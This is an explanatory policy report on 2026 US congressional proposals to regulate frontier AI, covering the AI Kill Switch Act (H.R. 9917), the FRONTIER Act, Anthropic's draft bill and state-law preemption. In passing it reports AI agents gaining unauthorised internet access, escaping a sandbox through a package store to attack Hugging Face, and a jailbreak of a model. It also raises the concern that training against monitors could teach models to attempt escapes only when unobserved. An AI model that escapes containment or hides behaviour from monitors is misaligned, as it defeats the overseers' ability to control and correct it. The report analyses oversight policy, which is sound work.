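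## June to November 2026: competing federal bills and the dispute over state law

Speaker Johnson's caution in September was consistent with Congress's record on AI. Congress had passed a few narrow laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. It had never set general rules for the companies that develop AI. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

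State law was one of the main obstacles. Many AI companies and Republicans wanted federal law to replace state rules, so that developers would face one set of requirements. Most Democrats, and some Republicans, didn't want to give up the state laws before Congress agreed on a replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the Trump administration failed to get preemption into two bills in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from Trump's main tax and spending bill, and supporters then failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

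### Trump's order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law, so the order relied on federal agencies to pressure the states. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's outputs.

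The law firm Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* reported in the spring that the documents on broadband funding and consumer protection had not yet appeared, which left states unsure whether their laws were at risk. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws.

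Lawsuits had more effect. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the state's AI law on the same day the Justice Department intervened in a case against it. Three days later, the court blocked the law entirely. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement.

The administration could therefore weaken state laws one at a time, but only Congress could displace them nationwide. Lieu's office made the same point the day after Trump signed the order. From then on, anyone proposing a general AI law had to decide what to do about state laws, and that decision often determined who supported the proposal.

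### The June draft

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI.

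In return, the largest developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. They would also have undergone audits twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft closely followed the frontier AI laws of California and New York and a similar bill in Illinois.

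A document from Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" those three states' safety rules, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The draft would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI-generated content.

Developing a model is hard to separate from using it. For example, a state might require a chatbot company to protect children, and the company might have to retrain its model to comply. Critics thought the preemption would reach further than the sponsors said.

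Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Both groups endorsed Lieu's kill switch bill the following month. Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission did not support the draft (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

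In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet, but thought its preemption was so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The White House was another obstacle because it was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

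### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part of the draft on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They introduced it on 23 July, the same day as H.R. 9917. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, linked the bill to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. In a release from Trahan's office, she said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

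The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. The duties increase with the size of the company:

- **Any developer of a frontier model** would publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
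- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish and follow a risk plan, hire an independent auditor every year, and send Commerce regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also retain a licensed verification organisation, which would report on them at least every six months.

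The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its own plan, while the verification organisation would have the harder job of judging whether the plan was good enough. The bill would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This seems reasonable in principle, but nobody has a reliable way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a biological attack, so two competent organisations could study the same model and disagree.

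Companies would choose and presumably pay these organisations, which could discourage them from reporting unwelcome findings. Commerce could revoke an organisation's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. But people harmed by a model could sue the organisation that had approved it only if they could show wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Commerce would need a new law to cover those models. H.R. 9917 would let DHS raise or lower its thresholds.

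The summer's incidents show why the reporting rules matter. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident. It doesn't exclude tests, except for deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. If the 72-hour reporting period had started with OpenAI's security alert on 19 July, the company's report would have been due on 22 July, 12 days before the deadline under H.R. 9917. By then OpenAI had already publicly disclosed the incident. But the agents' unauthorised internet access in May might also have counted as a loss of control, a term the FRONTIER Act doesn't define. In that case, Commerce could have learned of the problem more than a month before the attack.

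More reporting could also distort training. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a company could reduce the number of escapes it has to report by training its models to stop trying, or to try only when nobody is watching. It might do the second by accident if it trained a model against the monitors it used to count escapes. In either case, Commerce would receive fewer reports and would need the auditors to find out why.

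### How Commerce could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act has its own legal kill switch, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

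Commerce could act before an incident occurred. A verification organisation that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. Commerce probably could not have used the power against Fable 5 on the evidence Anthropic described, because a narrow jailbreak that revealed minor, known vulnerabilities does not plausibly threaten 50 people. The Hugging Face attack was an unsupervised cyberattack, but Commerce would still have needed evidence of a risk on that scale.

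The bill gives companies much more procedure than H.R. 9917. Suppose Commerce served a provisional order on 1 March 2027, the date used earlier to illustrate Lieu's bill:

- **11 March:** The company's time to request a hearing runs out.
- **10 April:** If the company asked on the last day, Commerce must decide by now. At the hearing, Commerce has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
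- **15 April:** The provisional order expires, unless Commerce has replaced it with a final one.
- **13 July:** A final order issued on 14 April expires, unless Commerce renews it on the basis of new findings.

The company could also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and Commerce would have 14 days to answer. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. H.R. 9917 has none of these protections.

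Lieu's bill is easier on companies in one respect, though, because they could probably challenge a DHS order in court on its first day. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one. A company with a strong case could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Its executives would risk up to ten years in prison if they wilfully defied the order.

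Unlike H.R. 9917, the July text does not require developers to build or maintain an off switch. A company could receive an order to suspend a model and only then discover that it doesn't know where all the copies are, as OpenAI did in July.

### Narrower preemption, with no end date

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still pass laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and decide how their own agencies use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

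This was a big concession on subject matter. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft, now supports the bill. But the bill dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower preemption would be permanent unless Congress changed it.

The word "new" could also lead to lawsuits. California might argue that its 2025 law, SB 53, survives because it is an existing obligation. Trahan's summary suggests it would not, and the bill forbids states to "enforce" such obligations as well as to adopt them.

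California might still be able to require kill switches under the bill. A duty to be able to shut a model down is not clearly a matter of disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, and the bill doesn't expressly stop a state from ordering a shutdown. But its clause on outside audits would probably block California's plan to have independent organisations check that the switches work.

Rep. Jay Obernolte argues in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Companies would gain something from filing one incident report instead of several. However, the main state laws were still very similar, so the patchwork was small. The stronger argument for uniformity is that future state laws might conflict.

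The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for a September committee vote. After the Hugging Face attack, he also wanted to add language on containment, meaning keeping a model inside the environment its developer intended (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July text would require OpenAI to report an escape but sets no standard for the sandbox. A containment rule could address the cause of the July attack more directly than any shutdown order if it covered systems such as the package store the agents used to reach the internet.

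### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds are almost the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*).

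Anthropic had good reason to want this after its experience in June. Judges are harder for a president to direct than a cabinet secretary, and they can act within hours in an emergency. But they would need evidence, and in June officials relied on a new jailbreak that they and Anthropic interpreted very differently. A judge with no technical staff might take days to decide who was right, while the model stayed online.

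Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would examine companies periodically and tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk within 72 hours. They would only have to register with the department, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires a licence. Companies could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the results, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its annual auditors.

Safety advocates were angry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The second claim depends partly on what would happen to the government's other powers. Hashim would be right if the new law replaced Commerce's power to send a letter like the one in June, but if Commerce kept that power, the court procedure would add an option.

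Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, although the company had asked Congress in June not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law (Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). After the backlash, Anthropic admitted that the part on state law was imprecise and said it would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

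### Two outlines in November

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revised bill would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules and displace weaker ones, "to create a federal floor". It also provides for corrective orders, which could presumably require a company to fix a problem without suspending its model.

A federal floor would require someone to compare state laws with the federal one. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, so if the revision keeps the 72-hour federal deadline, California's would be weaker and would be preempted. But SB 53 might cover some incidents that the federal law doesn't, which would make it stronger in that respect. Congress would have to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual requirements.

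Trahan said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service, but it had not appeared by the end of the month. She released the summary as "her" updated bill, and it is unclear whether Obernolte accepts it. A federal floor gives up much of the uniformity he wanted, because states can set stricter rules above it.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline includes an emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. Much will depend on how the bill defines "dangerous", since H.R. 9917 and the FRONTIER Act have very different triggers.

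### Where Lieu stands on state law

Lieu does not oppose preemption in principle. In December 2025 he said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. In November he asked whether the industry wanted the federal government or 50 states to regulate AI. But he would reject a federal ceiling, so he could not support the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's revision is much closer to his position.

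Lieu is drafting "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill" with a federal floor. His question appeals to companies that would prefer one regulator to 50, but under that floor they could still face 50 sets of stricter rules. His offer is most attractive if the federal standard is strong enough that few states see a need to add to it.

The proposals differ most in what the government must show before it can stop a model:

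| Proposal | Who orders a stop | Trigger | Review | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Petition to DHS within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Remains in force, apart from open-records rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Hearing at Commerce, then federal district court after a final order | No new state duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports; Trahan's revision would keep stricter state laws |
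| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government | A dangerous model | Depends on the bill text | Depends on the bill text |
| Anthropic's October draft | Federal judge, at the government's request | Imminent risk on a similar scale to the FRONTIER Act's | The court decides before the model stops | Overrides some disclosure and reporting laws; Anthropic has promised a rewrite |

Senator Kennedy's bill has no place in the table because it would leave the decision to the company.

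### A shutdown power without testing or audits

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that four duties recur in American and foreign laws on frontier AI: developers must write a safety plan, publish it, assess their models' dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. H.R. 9917 does not include any of these duties.

DHS would therefore have the power to stop a model but little independent information about which models to worry about. As a result, officials might shut down a useful model because of an alarming but harmless event, or leave a dangerous one running because its developer sounded confident. Regular audits would also give DHS an outside opinion when a company disputed an order, and auditors could test the off switch before anyone needed it.

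The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release but give it no power to block them. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the results. The institute suggests that government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, because there are only about five frontier developers.

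There is still a good case for passing the shutdown bill first. An emergency power is useful even when testing fails, as it often will. OpenAI was running a safety test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The shutdown bill could also take effect much sooner, because DHS could issue emergency orders under H.R. 9917 immediately. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until 29 June 2027 to write the licensing rules for verification organisations. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a licensed organisation, so their first assessments might not begin until mid-2028.

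Passing H.R. 9917 alone would also avoid the fight over state law, but it would give Republicans none of the preemption many of them want. Some members might then decide they had dealt with AI and lose interest in audits. Others might find an audit bill easier to support once DHS clearly needed the information. It's hard to know which effect would be larger.

If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile them. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Commerce's emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such an action only if it expressly referred to that procedure, and H.R. 9917 doesn't. DHS could argue that its own orders respond to incidents that have already happened, but a company facing a shutdown would say that the order's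 real purpose was to prevent future harm. Congress could prevent this dispute by adding a sentence to either bill.

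## November and December 2026: the attempt to pass the bill before Congress ends

Neither H.R. 9917 nor the FRONTIER Act had reached the House floor by 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress from the Republicans. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats flipped seven Senate seats, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Republicans had held the Senate 53–47, so Democrats and their independent allies should have 54 seats in January if they lost none of their own.

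The new House majority will be large, but the newly elected members can't vote on Lieu's bill in December. *List of Democrats Who Voted Against Hakeem Jeffries for House Speaker* (Skinner, Mesa and Miller, 2026) reports that the incoming Democrats nominated Jeffries by 251 votes to 11. Those 262 votes may include a few from delegates, who represent places such as Guam and can't vote on the final passage of a bill.

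### Lieu's push for a December vote

Lieu complained for much of the year that Republicans had done nothing. On 15 July he said he couldn't name one law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed this term (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). He overlooked the Take It Down Act, although that law puts duties on websites, not on the companies that develop AI.

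Kill switches had become a campaign issue by the autumn. An article that Ted Lieu's office reposted on 23 October called the idea "an easy sell on the campaign trail". It also reported critics' complaints that such proposals were political theatre, faced serious technical problems and left questions of liability unresolved. The liability complaint is fair, because customers who lose a service because of a government order will want to know whether anyone owes them compensation.

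In his 9 November interview with Bloomberg Government, Lieu called the kill switch "a common sense idea that should be put into law", according to Broadband Breakfast. He will succeed Pete Aguilar, another California Democrat, as caucus chair. Aguilar will become the majority whip and count votes.

On 1 December Lieu was due to discuss AI policy at the National Press Club with Drew Clark, Broadband Breakfast's publisher. *Rep. Ted Lieu Joins 7-Member Congressional Lineup* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), which announced the event, introduced him as a co-sponsor of the American Leadership in AI Act, his milder bill with Obernolte. Republican leaders who wanted to send Trump a bipartisan AI bill could choose that one instead. The event doesn't appear to have led to a committee date or a new sponsor for H.R. 9917.

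### Where the bill stands

The bill's introduction is the only formal step in the official House record. The bill is still with the Homeland Security Committee. The committee's subcommittee that oversees CISA would be the natural place for a hearing, but there is no public sign that the subcommittee or the full committee has held one. Ted Lieu's office named only one co-sponsor, Moran, when it announced the bill.

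The bill also seems to have no Senate companion, meaning an identical bill that senators could work on at the same time. Senator Kennedy's bill can't serve as one because it would leave the company in control of the switch.

On 5 December, the 119th Congress had 29 days left. Only 18 were weekdays that weren't public holidays, and Congress rarely works through the whole Christmas period.

The practical deadline may be earlier still, because the Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or send it back. If he does neither and Congress is still in session, the bill becomes law without his signature. If Congress has adjourned by then, the bill dies. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it.

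If the bill reached Trump on Tuesday 22 December, the ten days would end on Saturday 2 January. If it reached him a day later, Congress would expire before the ten days ended, and he could kill the bill by doing nothing. Unless supporters can count on his signature, they have 17 days left to get the bill to him, and fewer if Congress adjourns for good before January.

### Getting it through the House

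Ordinarily, the committee's Republican chair would schedule a markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full House. House rules require a few days' notice of a markup, time for dissenting members to file their views, and 72 hours for everyone to read the result. If the chair gave notice on Monday 7 December, the committee could vote on Thursday the 10th and the House on Thursday the 17th.

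The Republican majority leader would have to schedule floor time for the bill. The Rules Committee, which works closely with the Speaker, would normally set the terms of debate, and a simple majority could then pass the bill. Leaders can speed this up by waiving most of the waiting periods, but neither the committee nor the leadership has shown any public sign of wanting to.

The Speaker could skip the committee by letting the House suspend its rules. Suspension limits debate to 40 minutes and prevents members from offering amendments on the floor, but the bill would need two-thirds of the votes cast, or 290 if all 435 members voted. Democrats hold fewer than half the seats, so at least 73 of those 290 votes would have to come from Republicans.

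Suspension is the quickest route, and the House could finish in an afternoon. It would also suit a bipartisan bill that most voters like in principle. The House passed the Take It Down Act this way in April 2025 by 409–2, and Trump signed it the following month. But the Senate had already approved that bill unanimously, and Melania Trump had campaigned for it. Lieu's bill has no supporter with comparable influence over the White House.

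A suspension vote would also leave little chance to fix the bill's text in public. The sponsors and leaders could agree on changes beforehand, such as a narrower exclusion for testing, and bring the amended version to a vote. Otherwise the House would vote on a draft that may not cover the Hugging Face attack.

Lieu could try to bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which lets a majority of the House take a bill away from a committee. The petition requires 218 signatures, and the committee must first have had the bill for 30 legislative days, or days when the House formally meets. That period has probably passed, because the brief sessions the House holds during a recess can count.

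Once a petition has enough signatures, another seven legislative days must pass, and the Speaker can then take up to two more to schedule the vote. If 218 members signed on 7 December and the House met every weekday, the vote could come around 18 December. The House often meets only three or four days a week, so the vote would probably come later.

Delays like this are common. Supporters of extending health insurance subsidies got their 218th signature on 17 December 2025, and the House voted on 8 January 2026. A vote on 8 January 2027 would come five days after the AI Kill Switch Act expired.

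Democrats would also need several Republicans to defy their leaders. That would be hard even for Moran, who might want the bill to pass but presumably also wants to stay on good terms with the leaders who influence his committee posts. Nobody appears to have filed a petition for H.R. 9917.

### The Senate problem

If the House passed the bill, the Senate would have very little time to act on it. The Senate's Republican majority leader could bring up the bill without sending it to committee, but would need every senator's consent to pass it quickly. Rand Paul has already refused that consent for Kennedy's weaker bill.

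If Paul objected again, supporters would need 60 votes to end debate. Even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted yes, they would need 13 Republicans. They might also have to end debate twice, once to take up the bill and once to pass it, which can take most of a week. Majority leaders usually reserve that much December floor time for nominations and bills that Congress has to pass.

A lame duck Congress can still pass significant laws when most of the work is already done. Congress created CISA in the 2018 lame duck session. The House gave final approval on 13 November, a week after Democrats won control of the chamber, and Trump signed the law three days later. But the House had first passed that bill in December 2017, and the Senate had passed its version in October 2018. H.R. 9917 hasn't reached a vote in either chamber.

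### The defence bill

Lieu's best chance of enacting the bill this month is probably to attach it to another bill, such as the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorises defence spending. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, often in December, so members regularly try to add unrelated measures to it.

This year's House version of the NDAA is H.R. 8800 (House Armed Services Committee, *FY27 NDAA Resources*). *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported on 23 July that the House had passed it 216–212, largely along party lines. Lieu and Moran introduced the kill switch bill the same day, too late to offer it as a House amendment. Shutdown language would now have to come from the Senate or from negotiations over the final version.

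The narrow vote in July could help Lieu. If two members had switched sides, the bill would have failed on a tie. Republican leaders may therefore need some Democratic votes to pass the final version in the House, and they will certainly need some in the Senate if opponents make them get 60 votes. Democrats can ask for additions in return, although the kill switch would compete with many other requests.

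The Democratic and Republican leaders of the two Armed Services committees negotiate the final text. Before adding a provision from outside defence policy, they usually seek agreement from the leaders of the committees responsible for the subject. For a bill about CISA, those leaders would include Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, so he might be able to block this route without objecting on the Senate floor.

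Republicans who failed to get preemption of state AI laws into last year's defence bill could also ask for it in exchange for including the kill switch. Lieu might accept a deal that kept stricter state laws in force, but he would lose many Democratic votes if the deal barred states from going further than federal law.

There is a good precedent for adding AI and cybersecurity measures to the NDAA. The fiscal 2021 act created a national programme to coordinate AI research and gave CISA the power to subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable equipment. Trump vetoed it on 23 December 2020 for reasons unrelated to those measures. The House voted to override him on 28 December and the Senate on 1 January, two days before the Congress ended. If Trump vetoed H.R. 9917 as a standalone bill, Lieu could not expect both chambers to return over the holidays and override him by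 two-thirds.

It is unclear whether anyone has asked this year's negotiators to include AI shutdown language. Once they publish a final text, members will have little chance to add any, because leaders normally bring an agreed defence bill to the floor under terms that prevent amendments.

### A spending bill

The defence authorisation act provides no money, so Congress also has to pass 12 appropriations bills each year to fund the government. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a committee draft on 15 November. When Congress is this late, it keeps agencies open with temporary funding and often combines several of the bills into one package.

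Such a package could include the kill switch. Congress passed CIRCIA, the law on reporting cyberattacks to CISA, as part of one in March 2022. House rules generally forbid new policy in spending bills, but leaders waive them for final packages. The bill that funds DHS would be the natural choice, and it could also fund CISA's extra work, which H.R. 9917 does not do.

The Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the leaders of the two Appropriations committees would control what went into a year-end spending package. One of them, Susan Collins of Maine, has just lost her Senate seat, so she has a reason to finish the year's spending bills before she leaves.

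Democrats have the opposite incentive, because passing only a short extension of current funding would let them write the rest of the year's spending bills after they take control in January. Leaders usually keep short extensions free of controversial additions because a failed vote could close parts of the government. A short extension would therefore probably leave out the kill switch, and there is no public sign that anyone has tried to attach it to any spending bill.

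### Why Republican leaders might allow a vote

The off switch is popular with both Republican and Democratic voters, and a conservative Texan co-authored H.R. 9917. Republican leaders could pass the bill and take credit for acting after the summer's attacks, and they could insist on changes while they still control the text. In January, Democrats will decide what reaches the floor, and Lieu is already drafting a broader bill on testing and audits.

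The power would also go to a Republican administration first, so Republicans have less reason to fear misuse before January 2029 than Democrats do.

On the other hand, a vote would give the incoming chair of the Democratic caucus a victory just before he takes office. It would also use up one of the more popular parts of any AI deal without getting preemption in return. Kennedy already thought in September that an AI bill was probably impossible in the lame duck session. The election has given Republicans a new reason to act while they can, but there is no public sign that they have changed their minds.

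Deseret News' *Democrats elect historic leadership team as they prepare to take House majority* (2026) reports that House Republicans also shook up their top ranks when they chose leaders for the next Congress. Members preparing for the minority have many other things to argue about in December, and they could easily postpone a bill that no committee has examined.

### Why Democrats might wait

Lieu's colleagues could get a stronger bill by waiting a month. Once Democrats chair the committees in January, they could hold hearings, fix the definition of an incident and combine the shutdown power with audits. They could also subpoena evidence that companies have so far been free to withhold. In September, three House Democrats who lead the party's work on AI demanded information about rogue agents from five technology executives, according to Lieu's office, but as members of the minority they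 could not compel answers.

Some Democrats may also dislike the bill's choice of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). NPR lists the department's independence among the subjects Democrats may investigate next year. The 11 members who opposed Jeffries' nomination want him to do more against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of DHS. Members who think DHS abuses its existing powers may not want to let it switch off a company's main product.

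Lieu's best argument for hurrying is that a dangerous model could appear before the new Congress has time to act. On 10 October his office reposted a report that OpenAI had halted some internal work on an unreleased model after early tests suggested it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. No law required OpenAI to stop. If a company in the same position chose to continue in February, DHS would have no shutdown power unless Congress had already passed the bill.

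Another reason to hurry is that the bill needs Republican support to pass in December, and that support could make Trump more willing to sign it. If Lieu waits, he loses that advantage unless he can persuade many of the same Republicans to vote for a bill from a Democratic House.

### Would Trump sign it?

Trump doesn't appear to have taken a public position on H.R. 9917. His administration has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. CNBC reported that the White House hosted AI companies on 4 August to discuss a framework for reviewing the cybersecurity abilities of their most advanced models. In September, Trump dismissed calls to limit AI.

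The bill's name is another problem. If Trump signed a law called the AI Kill Switch Act, Rubio's diplomats would find it harder to deny that an American kill switch exists. Congress could easily change the title, however.

Trump might still like what the bill does. His administration has already forced one company to withdraw its best models, and H.R. 9917 would give it a clearer legal power that also covers American users. He has often favoured a strong executive, and the bill leaves the decision to someone he can dismiss. Signing it would also let him claim to have made AI safer without limiting how companies train their models.

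He qualified his threat to become "Mr. Veto" by adding, according to NPR, "at some point we'll probably make deals." The threat also concerned Democrats' legislation after they took control, not a bill from the current Congress. He would probably sign a defence or spending bill that included a modest version of the kill switch if he liked the rest of it. His decision on a separate bill is much harder to predict.

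If the president vetoed a bill next year, Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even if all 262 votes for and against Jeffries came from full members, Democrats would need 28 House Republicans. They would also need 13 Republican senators if they hold 54 Senate seats. A popular bill could win that many Republicans, but they rarely vote to override a president of their own party.

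### If the bill lapses

If H.R. 9917 expires on 3 January, Lieu could reintroduce the same text within days under a new number, but Moran and any other supporters would have to sign on again.

An unchanged bill would probably return to Homeland Security, this time with a Democratic chair. If Lieu added testing, audits or rules for developers outside CISA's usual work, the House could also refer it to Energy and Commerce, which already has the FRONTIER Act. More committees would bring more expertise, but each could delay the bill or demand changes.

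Lieu may also want to change who the bill covers. He told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, but he did not rule out making them "part of the alert system" later. Reporting might be possible for those models, but Lieu would have to change the revenue test, which excludes developers that earn nothing from models they give away.

Lieu's new post as caucus chair will help, but it doesn't let him schedule his own bill. The caucus chair runs meetings of the party's members, helps shape its public message and takes part in leadership discussions. The Speaker and majority leader decide when the House votes, and committee chairs decide which bills to work on. Democrats have nominated Jeffries for Speaker and Katherine Clark for majority leader. Lieu will be able to press them privately and organise support among members.

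Lieu will have to compete for his fellow Democrats' attention. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the party taking over Congress thought the rapid growth of AI demanded action. But AI was not among the top priorities Jeffries listed after winning the nomination. Skinner and colleagues report that he named the costs of groceries, petrol, housing and health care, along with investigations of the Trump administration.

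The bill would still be hard to pass in the Senate even with a Democratic majority. Paul would lose his committee chair but could still object to a quick vote, and with 54 seats Democrats would need six Republicans to end debate. Kennedy might be one of them, since he already wants companies to have an off switch, but he deliberately left the government out of his own bill. To win his vote, Lieu might have to give up the government's power to order a shutdown and keep only the duty on companies, or at least put a judge in charge of that power.
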